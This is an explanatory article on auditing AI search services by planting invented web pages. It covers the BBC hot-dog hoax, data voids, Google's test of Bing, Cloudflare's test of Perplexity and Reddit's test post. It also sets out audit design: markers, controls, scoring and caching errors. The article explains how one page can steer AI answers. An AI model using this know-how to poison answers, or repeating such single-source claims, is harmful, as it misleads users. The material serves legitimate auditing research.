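# Auditing AI Search by Planting Web Pages: Methods and Ethics

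## What a planted-content audit is and how a web page reaches an AI answer

In a planted-content audit, the auditor publishes invented content on the web and then checks whether an AI service uses it. The target is usually an AI search service, which searches or fetches web pages and writes an answer from them. Examples are ChatGPT with search and Google's AI Overviews (the AI answers at the top of Google's results). The page the auditor publishes, called the planted page, normally carries a marker, or canary, which is an invented word, name, figure or code that lets the auditor trace an answer to the page. Uptake is the appearance of planted content in an answer, whether the service cites the page, uses it without a citation or only lists it as a source.

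Outsiders use this method because they have few other ways to study how AI search uses web pages. A true fact may appear on hundreds of pages, and nobody outside the company can tell which of them an answer drew on. An invented fact appears on only one page at first, which makes it easier to trace.

### The hot-dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a small audit of this kind that podcasts and newsletters retold for months. Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (getting pages to rank well), had told him that a single article anywhere on the internet could change what AI tools tell other people. Germain found this hard to believe, so he tried it, as he recalled on the radio programme On Point, in *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*

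Germain spent about 20 minutes writing "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" and put it on his personal website, which he described as basically a business card. The article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. He ranked himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

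Less than 24 hours later, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was not. Some answers included a remark that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the line "this is not satire" to it. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes him as saying that, for a while after that, the AIs "seemed to take it more seriously".

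He planted a second page, this one about the traffic police who were best at hula-hooping, with made-up officers from real cities. While interviewing him for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Kendra Pierre-Louis typed the query into Google. The AI Overview drew on Germain's website and described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who directed traffic with hoops, and an Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who kept three hoops spinning while she worked.

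### After the story came out

The BBC published Germain's article, "I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI—and it only took 20 minutes", on 18 February 2026, according to the show notes for the Science Quickly episode *A tech journalist, some hot dogs and an AI hoax*. Within days, other people asked the same services his question and got conflicting results.

Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, and the AI Overview replied that no prominent ones were known for it. After more prompts, it mentioned a "misinformation case" about a journalist it did not name, and it did not link to the planted page or the BBC. ChatGPT first gave Gizmodo a list of hypothetical champions, headed by the journalist Kara Swisher. On a later prompt, it linked to Germain's page and dismissed it as misleading or humorous. On 23 February, eDiscovery Today published its own check, in which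 ChatGPT's answer omitted the planted page and Gemini's mentioned it as satire. But The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item dated 24 February, reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews late the night before.

All of these can be true. The questions were worded differently, the same question can get different answers on different tries, and none of the three outlets reported how many times it asked.

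It is also unclear why Google's answer changed. Germain told On Point that it changed shortly after he contacted the company, which he did before his article came out, but he also said the false answer had lasted for weeks. The first statement is hard to reconcile with The Donut's seeing the false answer five days after publication. Google may have changed the answer manually, or it may have changed without Google's intervention because articles explaining the hoax outnumbered the one page that stated it as fact. By 27 May, when On Point's host asked Google the question live on air, the answer described the idea as "a deliberate internet hoax" and cited Germain.

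Publicity doesn't always correct an answer, though. In 2024 AI Overviews recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. Fortune (2024), citing The Verge, reported that Google was still giving the advice some weeks later, now with a Business Insider article about the error as its source. The hula-hooping officers also still appeared in AI Overviews when Pierre-Louis looked for them after the BBC had exposed both pages, so whatever had changed for the hot-dog question had not kept planted pages out of answers in general.

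An attempt to repeat Germain's result failed. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from him with an article that put her first at a later contest, in Paris as he remembered it. The AI answer still named Germain as champion, though he could not recall whether it came from Google or ChatGPT. He told Scientific American that the BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, if only to deny it, and so gave his page more weight in search. That is a reasonable guess. The two tests also differed, because Germain's page was the only one on its topic, while Notopoulos's had to compete with existing coverage of him and may have appeared after the companies had made changes. Her failure therefore does little to weaken his result, and two attempts show almost nothing about how often such a page succeeds.

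Germain showed that one unvetted page on an obscure site can supply the substance of an AI answer within a day. This is an existence claim, a claim that a service can do something, and one good case is enough to establish it. People usually hear "It's this easy" as a rate claim, a claim about how often something happens. Supporting a rate claim requires a sample of pages and questions, which he did not collect.

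On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers in Search. PPC Land (2026) reported that the change added no new rules, and eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connected it with the BBC investigation. The policies now count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as spam, and offending sites may rank lower in the results or disappear from them. Germain said he found someone else using the trick on the day of the update. When a planted page fails today, a spam filter may have caught it, and auditors cannot tell this from outside apart from a case where the service read the page and rejected it.

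### The route from page to answer

A page has to get through roughly six stages before any of its content reaches a user.

1. Crawling. A search engine's crawler, a program that moves around the web by following links, finds the page and downloads it. A page with no links to it can wait a long time for this unless its owner submits the address.
2. Indexing. The engine processes the text and adds it to its index, the stored catalogue of pages from which it picks results. Engines leave out many pages that they have crawled.
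3. Search. A user asks a question. The service may answer from the language model alone, with no search. If it does search, it turns the question into one or more queries, often in different words from the user's, and gets back a ranked list of pages.
4. Fetching. For some results the service makes do with text that the search engine already holds. For others its fetcher, the program that downloads a page to answer a question, requests the page from the site.
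5. Selection. The service keeps the passages that seem to bear on the question and drops the rest.
6. Writing. Those passages go into the model's input alongside the question, and the model composes an answer from the two, usually with links.

Products differ in the details, and some search again after a first round of reading, but this outline is enough to explain the hot dog case. By the writing stage, the model had a question about hot-dog-eating journalists and a page that answered exactly that question, with no source from South Dakota to compare it with. Gizmodo reported that Gemini's text was nearly a verbatim copy of the page.

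The outline also shows why Claude's result is hard to interpret. Germain wrote that Claude "wasn't fooled". Gizmodo was more careful and left open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page. Claude may also have answered without searching, or the page may have ranked too low in whatever index it searched. The result reflects Claude's judgment only if the page reached the model and the model then discounted it.

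An auditor can narrow this down by checking the planted page's server log. A visit from the service's fetcher means that the page got at least as far as stage four. The absence of a visit is weaker evidence, since the service may have used a stored copy. The auditor can also give the service the page's address, which skips the search, and see what it returns. Germain's published accounts mention neither check.

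### Retrieval and training

Retrieval, the route just described, is easy to confuse with training. Gizmodo's article attributes the problem to companies scraping the web and "feeding it into the model without any vetting". That describes training, which is almost certainly not how Germain got into the answers.

To train a model, a developer gathers an enormous body of text up to a cutoff date and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. This takes months, and the developer then releases the model with its knowledge fixed at the cutoff. For Gemini 3, Google's current model family at the time of the test, the cutoff was January 2025, a year before the championship was invented. As Futurism correctly explained, the trick works when AI tools look something up because it isn't in their training data.

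Retrieval and training leave an auditor different evidence. Retrieved content can appear within hours, often with a link. It should disappear when the user switches search off, and it tends to change when the page changes, as it seems to have done after Germain's edit. Content from training appears even with search off, has no link, and stays in that model even if the author deletes the page, though a single page on a minor site may well leave no detectable trace in the model. Server logs also help to tell the two routes apart. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot to build its search index and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages at a user's request, and each program sends its name to the sites it visits.

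An auditor can be confident that planted content reached an answer through search if it appears the morning after the page is published. If it appears a year later without a link, it may have come from training data, so the auditor has to ask again with search off before saying how it got there.

### Data voids

Germain's topic was a data void, a search topic with little or no reliable content. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing and the technology scholar danah boyd introduced the term in a 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society. They worried about manipulation, because when few good pages match a query, anyone who publishes a page on the topic can dominate the results. A manipulator can even create the void by coining a phrase, publishing pages about it and then encouraging people to search for it.

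When search engines returned ranked links, a searcher who landed on Germain's site could see whose site it was and think, "Well, maybe he's biased," as Germain put it to Scientific American. An AI search service rewrites the same single page as a paragraph in its own style, and the reader has to follow a link, if there is one, to see how little supports it.

According to Germain, OpenAI and Google both objected that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating tech journalist is. They have a point, since Gizmodo found that Google's own data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic. If services give wrong answers only to questions that no one asks, the harm is small.

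Germain replies that the same thing happens with questions people do ask. He pointed to a brand of cannabis gummies whose claim to be "free from side effects" had appeared in AI answers, and to answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts that relied on the companies' own promotion. He also cited a study, without naming it, in which ChatGPT drew on a company's own blog post ranking itself first in about 44 percent of "best" queries. These topics have plenty of pages but may lack reliable ones, in which case they are data voids too. However, the evidence that questions people do ask are affected comes from existing answers Germain found, where he had to infer who was influencing what, rather than from his hot dog experiment.

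A test from later in the year adds some weight to the objection. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools already cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly failed to get into the tools' answers. An invented concept has no competing pages, more or less by definition, so success with one is a poor guide to what would happen on a topic others have written about.

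### Three reasons to plant a page

Germain wanted to know whether the services would repeat a falsehood. The false claim has to be plausible enough for its repetition to be informative. It also has to be one that a careful reader would have caught, or the test is unfair. A championship that no other source mentions meets that standard fairly well.

Other auditors plant pages to trace where a service gets its content, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the planted content is false. The classic case predates AI search. In late 2010 Google suspected that Bing was copying its results, so it rigged its own search engine to show an unrelated page as the top result for each of about a hundred nonsense words. Its engineers searched for those words and clicked the planted results on computers running Microsoft's browser and the Bing toolbar. Within weeks Bing was returning the same pairings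 for a handful of the words. The pairings could not have led anyone to believe anything false, but they worked as evidence because Bing could not have produced them by coincidence. A string of random letters on a web page can be used in the same way to trace the sources of an AI search service.

The remaining purpose is to measure how a service handles pages, such as whether it prefers newer ones or discounts those labelled as satire. This takes several versions of a page that differ in one feature, and many questions about each. Germain's "not satire" edit was an improvised experiment of this sort, with one page, one change and no unedited copy for comparison. The answers seemed to treat the page as more credible afterwards, but they had been varying before he edited it. A proper test on Google requires many answers, and Google's spam policies forbid automated queries without its express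 permission.

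## Designing the planted page and deciding what counts as a hit

Germain's hot-dog page was enough to show that a planted page can get into AI answers. Measuring how often this happens requires a different test, so an auditor should decide which claim to make before writing the page.

### One good case or a sample

For an existence claim, the auditor needs one case with no other plausible explanation. Because the claim is only that something can happen, the auditor can fairly choose the most favorable conditions, such as an empty topic, an established website and a question worded like the page's title. The auditor then has to rule out that the service guessed the content, found it somewhere else or took it from the question. Earlier failures don't count against the claim, and a failed attempt shows little on its own because the next page might succeed.

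An auditor who reports a rate, such as "the service repeats 30 percent of planted pages," has to specify which topics, websites, questions and days it covers. Conditions that make repetition more likely are harmless when the auditor claims only that it can happen, but they inflate a rate. The auditor also has to count every planted page, including those that no search engine picked up, and write down the scoring rule before reading the answers. Small scoring errors matter more for a rate, because nobody will read 5,000 answers as carefully as the auditor and others can read a single striking one.

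### Markers

An auditor who finds a marker in an answer can safely conclude that the answer drew on the planted page only if the marker was not on the web before the page was published, is too improbable to guess, and differs from page to page.

The auditor can check whether a word or phrase already appears online by searching for it verbatim on several search engines. Ordinary names are poor choices. For example, a search for "Danny Chen", the name of one of Germain's hula-hooping officers, would return results about many people.

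Random codes are the markers least likely to appear in an answer by chance. If a program draws eight characters at random from the 26 letters and ten digits, there are 36⁸ possible codes, or about 2.8 trillion. If an audit collects 10,000 answers while 100 codes are in use, and every answer contains one guess, there are at most a million chances of a match. The probability of at least one lucky match is therefore at most about 1 in 2.8 million. A four-digit number is much easier to match because it has only 10,000 possible values. Over a thousand guesses at one such number, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. These calculations assume that a program draws the code at random. People and language models asked to make up a random string tend to favour some patterns, so two sources with the same habits can produce the same string.

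If several planted pages share a code, an auditor can't tell which of them an answer came from. To avoid this, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, derived a new code for each test page from the page's identifier and a secret key. An auditor should also retire each code after use, because once it has appeared in a screenshot or a published report, the planted page is no longer its only source.

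A code such as "K7QX20RM" makes no claim, so it cannot show whether a service will repeat a falsehood. That test needs a plausible invented fact, but a language model can produce plausible text without having read the page. ChatGPT, for example, gave a list of hypothetical champions headed by Kara Swisher. If Germain's page had also put her first, the list would have looked like evidence that ChatGPT had used the page. His figure of 7.5 hot dogs would also have been weak evidence by itself. A model inventing a winning total might pick any whole or half number from 5 to 15, which gives it roughly a 1 in 21 chance of matching. It is much less likely to match the figure, the order of the names and the South Dakota championship all by chance.

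Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) made a sensible compromise in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, for which they planted 56 pages on invented topics. Each page made a fairly believable claim and included three to five odd details as markers. For example, a page claiming that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red mentioned a Prof. Benji Nato and an "AeroColor Safety Study 2025". The made-up statistics on some pages are less secure evidence. The team had ChatGPT write the pages, including these statistics, and later treated their appearance in an answer as a sign that the service had used the page. But ChatGPT was also one of the services tested, and a model may invent similar figures when asked about the same topic twice. The instruction to use unusually specific numbers reduces that risk, and few of the study's hits depended on uncited content.

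### Controls

The simplest control is to ask each service the questions before the page exists. If an answer already contains the planted claim, either the claim was already on the web or the model made it up. Guerra and colleagues recorded ChatGPT's answers for 23 of their 56 topics at this stage. In 17, the answer denied that the invented thing existed. The other six answers connected the question to something real, and three of those also contained claims with no source. Unsourced claims in three of 23 answers are a reason not to score answers by plausible facts alone. The questions at this stage should leave out the marker that the auditor will later look for, since the company may keep a record of them.

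However, the company may change its model or its search between the early round and the real one. To account for this, auditors can invent some extra items, publish nothing about them, and ask about them on the same days and in the same words as the published ones. A model asked "Why are the small planes at the airshow all red?" may accept the premise and give a reason. If a service gives confident explanations for 10 percent of the unpublished items, similar guesswork could account for some of its apparent hits on the published ones. It is best to invent all the items first and flip a coin for each to decide whether it gets a page, so that the auditor doesn't unconsciously publish the more believable ones.

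A matched page without the claim tests whether the model is making up a winner. A service might find any page about journalists who eat hot dogs, and the model might then name a champion because the user asked for one. The auditor therefore publishes a page of the same length and design, on the same site and the same day, that describes a similar contest but names no winner. This page needs its own invented contest, or a search for one page will return both. The auditor can also change a detail instead of removing it, so that one contest's winner eats 7.5 hot dogs and the other's eats 11. If the answers about each contest give the figure from its own page, the model's general ideas about hot dogs can't explain the result.

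These controls can't distinguish a service that is bad at spotting falsehoods from one that repeats whatever it finds on the only page about a topic. So the auditor also publishes an equally obscure true claim, such as the number of steps in a small private building that no other web page describes. If a service repeats the true and false claims equally often, it is relying on single sources without telling them apart. If it repeats the true claim and rejects the false one, it is showing some discrimination. If it repeats neither, it may never have found the pages. Publishing a true claim as well would have helped to explain Claude's silence about the hot dogs. The two claims have to be equally surprising, which is difficult to arrange and partly a matter of opinion.

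An auditor doesn't need to run every check in every audit. If the planted page contains a long random code, asking the service about it before publishing the page adds very little, because no model would guess the code. But it is hard to support a claim that a service is gullible without also testing an obscure true fact.

### How much the question gives away

A search engine can easily find the planted page when a question contains an invented word, because no other page contains it. But ordinary users don't know the word. Guerra and colleagues give the example of an imaginary supplement called Ulvexa. A parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe for children will get the planted page if it is in the index, but if a parent asks which supplements are safe for children, the page has to compete with many others.

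Guerra and colleagues tested only questions that contained the invented terms or claims, assuming that a manipulator had already spread them among the people asking. They then added two more phrases from each planted page to the question. Across ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, the number of answers that cited, used or listed the page rose from 52 to 65 out of 168. The rise is modest and comes from a single day's answers, and chance may account for part of it. Because the original questions already contained strong clues to the planted page, removing the invented terms would probably change the count much more, though the researchers did not measure this.

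Naming the marker in the question also spoils it as evidence that the service used the page. If a user asks about "algorithmic sanctuary zones" and the answer contains that phrase, the service may only have repeated the question. The auditor should put one invented term in the question and check the answer for another that appears only on the page.

The wording of the question also limits what a hit can show. A question that includes the page's address tests whether the service can read the page. One that includes the invented term tests whether the service can find the page, and one in everyday words comes closest to testing whether anyone would come across the claim by accident. Auditors could have everyday questions written by people who have never seen the page, since the page's author tends to use wording close to its title.

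### Scoring the answers

Guerra and colleagues sort answers into four categories.

- Cited: the answer contains content from the planted page and a link to it.
- Used: the answer contains the content but no link.
- Listed: the link appears among the sources, but the answer contains nothing from the page.
- Absent: neither the content nor the link appears.

Whether "listed" should count as a hit depends on the audit's research question. A listing is good evidence that the service's search found the page, but a user who reads only the answer has not seen the false claim. Publishing the four counts separately is safest, because readers who define a hit differently can then calculate their own totals.

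An answer can also repeat a claim while warning against it. Guerra and colleagues call an answer flagged if it expresses any doubt or reservation near the planted content, and clear if it expresses none. The ChatGPT answer that linked to Germain's article but dismissed it would be cited and flagged. The AI Overview that mentioned a "misinformation case" is harder to classify. It had no link and gave no detail from the ranking, so "absent" seems right, even though the hoax had plainly affected the answer. The flagged category is very broad, since a remark that few outlets have covered the claim counts the same as advice not to rely on it. An auditor concerned with harm should probably separate mild hedges from outright rejections.

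A program can then label each answer by searching it for an exact string. This is cheap, gives the same result every time and works very well for random codes. It works badly for invented facts, because a search for "7.5" would miss "seven and a half hot dogs", and a search for the name of an invented study would count "I found no record of an AeroColor Safety Study 2025" as a hit.

Human coders handle both examples easily, but they get tired, and their expectations can influence their labels. Coders should not know whether an answer dates from before or after publication, and two of them should label the same answers independently. Their raw agreement can mislead when hits are rare. Two people who don't read the answers and each label a random tenth of them as hits will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects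 for chance agreement.

The newest option is to have a language model score the answers. Guerra and colleagues tested four models as judges on 38 answers that contained no link to the planted page. The researchers had checked these answers by hand and found that three used the page's content anyway. Sonar Pro and Claude each caught two of those three and wrongly marked three others as hits, a false alarm rate of almost 9 percent among the 35 answers that had not used the page. These error rates are very rough because the sample is so small, but they show how a judge's mistakes could distort a reported hit rate. If 50 of 1,000 answers really used the page, a judge with the same error rates would mark about 115 as hits, of which only about 33 would be real.

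The team used ChatGPT as the judge and had a person check every answer it marked as a hit. This corrects false positives but not missed hits, so an auditor should also read a random sample of the answers the judge marked as absent.

### Google's invented searches

An auditor who only wants to trace where a service gets its content avoids much of the difficulty, because the marker needn't deceive anyone about the world. Google's 2010 test of Bing, which used a hundred nonsense words, began with a misspelling. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* reports that Google's engineers had looked at searches for "torsoraphy", a misspelling of tarsorrhaphy, an eyelid operation. Google corrected the spelling and showed a Wikipedia page about the operation, and Bing showed the same page without correcting the spelling. In October the two engines' top results also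 began to overlap more. This was all consistent with copying, but two good search engines can also agree because both have found the right page.

Google therefore made up nonsense search terms for which no page was a correct result. Before the test, the terms returned nothing on either engine, or in a few cases a handful of poor matches. The page Google planted for "hiybbprqag" was about seating at a theatre in Los Angeles. Google's Amit Singhal explained in a post, quoted at length in CBS News' *Hiybbprqag?*, that the terms did not appear on the planted pages or in links to them. The marker was the pairing of term and page, which existed only in Google's results.

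About 20 engineers began searching and clicking on 17 December, and the first pairings appeared on Bing by the end of the month. Between seven and nine appeared in total, depending on when Google checked, and Google couldn't explain why the rest had failed. Those failures hardly matter for showing that Bing relied on Google at all. But the 7 to 9 percent success rate doesn't estimate how much Bing relied on Google in general, because Bing had almost no other information about the nonsense words, as it would for an ordinary search.

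Microsoft didn't deny using the data. Stefan Weitz, a director of Bing, told Search Engine Land that click data from people who had opted in was one of many signals, and that the experiment looked like "a hack to confuse and manipulate" those signals. Harry Shum, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Bing, called it "a spy-novelesque stunt", according to NDTV. At a conference that day, he said Bing used data its customers had made available, just as Google did (Los Angeles Times, *Google says Microsoft’s Bing is copying its search results*, 2011).

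Microsoft's defence suggests a control that Google left out, because its engineers clicked on planted results only on Google. If they had also searched for nonsense words on an unrelated website and clicked on planted links there, they could have seen whether Bing used clicks from Google in particular or from any site its users visited. The test showed that clicks on Google's results could change Bing's, but Microsoft could reasonably dispute that this was "copying".

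### Cloudflare's unlisted websites

Customers of Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, complained that Perplexity was still reading pages they had closed to it. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how Cloudflare tested this by buying several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It gave each one a robots.txt file, in which a site's owner states what automated programs may read, and used the file to disallow all of them. It also blocked the two programs that Perplexity openly uses. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, the answers described their contents in detail.

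Cloudflare could watch the requests as well as the answers. It reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared fetcher, requests came from a program that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, from internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. When Cloudflare blocked this program too, the answers became vaguer and lost the details of the original pages. This second block is a useful control, because it should have made no difference if Perplexity had been guessing or had found the details elsewhere.

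Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose fetcher read the robots.txt file and stopped. But in tests in autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues saw no request for robots.txt from ChatGPT's fetcher.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic. In TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company says the three to six million disguised requests a day that Cloudflare reported came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it isn't crawling. PC Gamer reported that Perplexity suggested Cloudflare may have wanted publicity.

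The BrowserBase reply concerns the volume of disguised traffic, which Cloudflare estimated by analysing requests across its network. The reply does little to weaken the test with planted domains, in which Perplexity's answers included content from pages marked as closed to all automated programs. The remaining dispute about that test is whether robots.txt applies to a fetch that a user has requested, which no planted page can settle. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking such programs, so its estimate of the volume deserves more caution than the test, which other people could repeat. The test questions were about the new domains themselves, so the results show what Perplexity would fetch on request, not what an ordinary user would encounter.

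### Reddit's test post

Reddit, the discussion site, used this method in a lawsuit it filed on 22 October 2025 against Perplexity and three companies that provide tools for collecting web data: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. According to its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit told Perplexity in May 2024 to stop using its content, and Perplexity's citations of Reddit then increased forty-fold. Reddit suspected that Perplexity was getting the posts from Google's results pages, which the other companies harvested in bulk despite Google's defences.

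Reddit created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that appeared nowhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents. Reddit calls the post a digital "marked bill", much as Singhal had compared Google's invented searches to marked bills in a bank.

Reddit concludes that the "only way" this could have happened is that Perplexity, one or more of its co-defendants, or both, scraped Google's results. If the post was as isolated as Reddit maintains, the content almost certainly passed through Google, but the test doesn't show whether Perplexity, SerpApi, or another company that collects and resells Google's results took it from there. Planting separate posts wouldn't help much, because every collector sees the same results pages. The three-sentence paragraph about the test also omits the wording of the post and the questions Reddit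 asked, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the questions contained the marker.

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported that Perplexity argued in its motion to dismiss that merely buying scraped data does not violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against getting around technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. Perplexity also complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing, which is close to the gap the test post leaves.

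Reddit amended its complaint in February 2026, and at the end of July Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of its claims about bypassing copyright barriers proceed (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026). According to a law firm's summary of the ruling, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he found it plausible that Perplexity itself got around Google's barrier, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the queries. He also let a civil conspiracy claim proceed, but dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims and one of the two claims against SerpApi for supplying the tools. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling doesn't confirm Reddit's account.

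Perplexity has also raised a free-speech defence, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The suit was still going in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to have the law firm Proskauer Rose defend it, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*. If the case brings out the companies' internal records, those could show who collected the test post from Google.

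## Indexing, fetching and stored copies as sources of error

Google, Cloudflare and Reddit all found the content they had planted. An auditor who doesn't find a planted claim learns much less, because the claim can get lost at almost any stage between the website and the answer. Most such failures have one of five explanations.

- The search engine behind the service never found the page, or found it and left it out of its index.
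- The page was in the index, but the service didn't retrieve it. It may have answered without searching, searched in different words or found other pages that ranked higher.
- The service requested the page but couldn't read it, perhaps because it received an error or because the text appears only after a script runs.
- The service used an old copy, from before the auditor added or changed the claim.
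- The model read the claim and rejected it.

Of the five explanations, only rejection reflects the model's judgment, so an uptake rate that ignores the other four can badly mislead. Suppose two services each repeat 16 of 100 planted pages. If 80 of the pages reached the first service's model and only 20 reached the second's, the first model repeated a fifth of the false claims it read and the second repeated four-fifths. The services have the same uptake rate even though the second model is far more credulous.

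A service can also retrieve a page and leave it out without having rejected it. When Guerra and colleagues gave ChatGPT a set of hard research questions, they analysed 229 pages that it cited and 9,358 that it retrieved but did not cite. Most of the uncited pages were presumably left out because they weren't useful for the answers, rather than because ChatGPT judged them false. If an answer mentions a planted claim and casts doubt on it, that is good evidence of rejection, and much stronger evidence than if the answer omits the claim.

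### How Chen and colleagues traced pages into answers

The best evidence on unreadable pages and old copies comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran their tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) and Google through their APIs (interfaces for programs), and a researcher typed questions into ten consumer apps. The team left Google's API tool out of most of the controlled tests because its results on their pages were too inconsistent.

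The team ran two websites with the same pages, one behind Cloudflare's network and one that visitors reached directly. They repeated each experiment on both to check that Cloudflare wasn't causing the results. Every page contained unguessable codes, and every address ended in a tag, a short label after a question mark, that was different for each service. The researchers could therefore tell which service had sent a request, even if the fetcher gave a false name.

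In a typical question, the team gave the service a page's address and asked for one of the codes on the page. To find out whether the service had kept the page, the team later asked for a different code, which the first answer hadn't included. If the service answered correctly and the server log showed no new request, it had stored the page and wasn't just repeating its earlier answer. The team tested each condition in at least three runs, with new pages each time.

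Because the questions supplied the address, the study tested how services read and reuse a page, not whether a search would have found it.

### Text that never reaches the model

Many websites send the browser a nearly empty page along with a script, a small program that fills in the text. Chen and colleagues tested AI systems on pages with one code in ordinary text and four supplied in other ways. The systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI returned only the code in ordinary text. They missed codes that a script had to unscramble and codes written as plain text inside a script block in the page's source.

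Google explains in its guide for site owners that its search can process text supplied by scripts. If other systems can't, an auditor who builds planted pages with a script-heavy website tool might find the claim only in AI Overviews and wrongly conclude that Google's model is the worst at screening out unreliable claims.

File types can cause the same kind of error. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded all eight types that the team tried, but OpenAI answered only from HTML, plain text, JSON and PDF, and refused Markdown, XML, CSV and Word documents. The refusals depended on the label that the server attached to each file. OpenAI read a page labelled as plain text but refused the identical page when it was labelled as Markdown. xAI read every type but used only the first half megabyte of a page, so a marker past that point would never appear in its answers.

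These problems are common on the ordinary web. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, used a simple program that doesn't run scripts to request 7,293 pages from popular sites, less popular sites and the sources of older AI answers. About 60 percent of the requests returned status 200, the code for success, but roughly a fifth of those responses lacked the page's main content. Some contained only menus and a frame, and others were bot checks or notices refusing access. The one-fifth figure is approximate because a language model did most of the labelling, and a review of a sample lowered the estimate for one part of the data from 25.5 to 20 percent. An auditor's own page should be plain HTML, and the auditor should download it with scripts off to confirm that the marker is there.

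The website's own protection can also cause errors. OpenAI warns advertisers that services such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which shield sites from attacks and scraping, sometimes block its crawlers by mistake. These services may block a request before it reaches the site's server, so the auditor sees an empty log and may wrongly conclude that the AI service never requested the page.

### A second account is not a second trial

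An auditor who asks friends to repeat a question from their own accounts may not get independent results. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. This happened in every completed API trial, including those in which the second customer sent the request from another country. The services also reused a page when the same customer switched to a different model.

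The apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat reused stored copies of pages across logins every time, and Grok did so in two of three trials. Gemini reused a copy only within the same login. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for each question.

If ten people ask ChatGPT about the same address within half an hour, all ten answers may rest on one download. If that download failed, or happened before the page was edited, all ten will be wrong for the same reason. The answers can still show how the model's wording varies, but they count as only one test of whether ChatGPT can fetch the page.

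When the auditor supplies the address, adding an invented parameter to the end of it, such as "?trial=7", can force a new download. All three API services treated the altered address as a new page. Standard marketing parameters are less reliable, because Anthropic ignored some of them and reused the old copy. Neither method works for an ordinary question, where the service finds the page through search and uses whatever address is in the index.

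### Edits that take hours to show up

To measure how quickly a correction reaches users, the team asked about a page, changed it and asked again after various delays. OpenAI gave updated answers from about 30 minutes onwards. Anthropic and xAI kept giving outdated answers for a day or more, and in a related test Anthropic kept stored copies of every HTML page for over three days.

In about 60 percent of the follow-up questions, OpenAI's answer was outdated even though its fetcher had just downloaded the new version of the page. The outdated answers took less time and used about a third less input text than the updated ones, as if the model had not read a new page. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model answers from the stored copy while the new download replaces it for the next question. This fits the evidence well, but it remains a guess because they can't see inside the service. If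 it is right, a correction to a page won't appear in answers until the next question.

The delays also appeared on websites the team didn't control. The team asked the AI systems for the current value of eight public counters, such as the number of blocks in a cryptocurrency's ledger, every 45 minutes for about three days. For most counters, Google's typical answer was nearly current. OpenAI's was about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

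If an auditor edits a planted page and soon asks again, the service may still answer from a stored copy of the original. Germain ran this risk when he added "this is not satire" to his article. Publishing two versions at separate addresses from the start is safer. An auditor who edits a single page can at least change a code on it with every edit, as the team did, to tell which version each answer came from. After the test, a service may also keep quoting a planted claim from an old copy when the auditor has already corrected or removed it.

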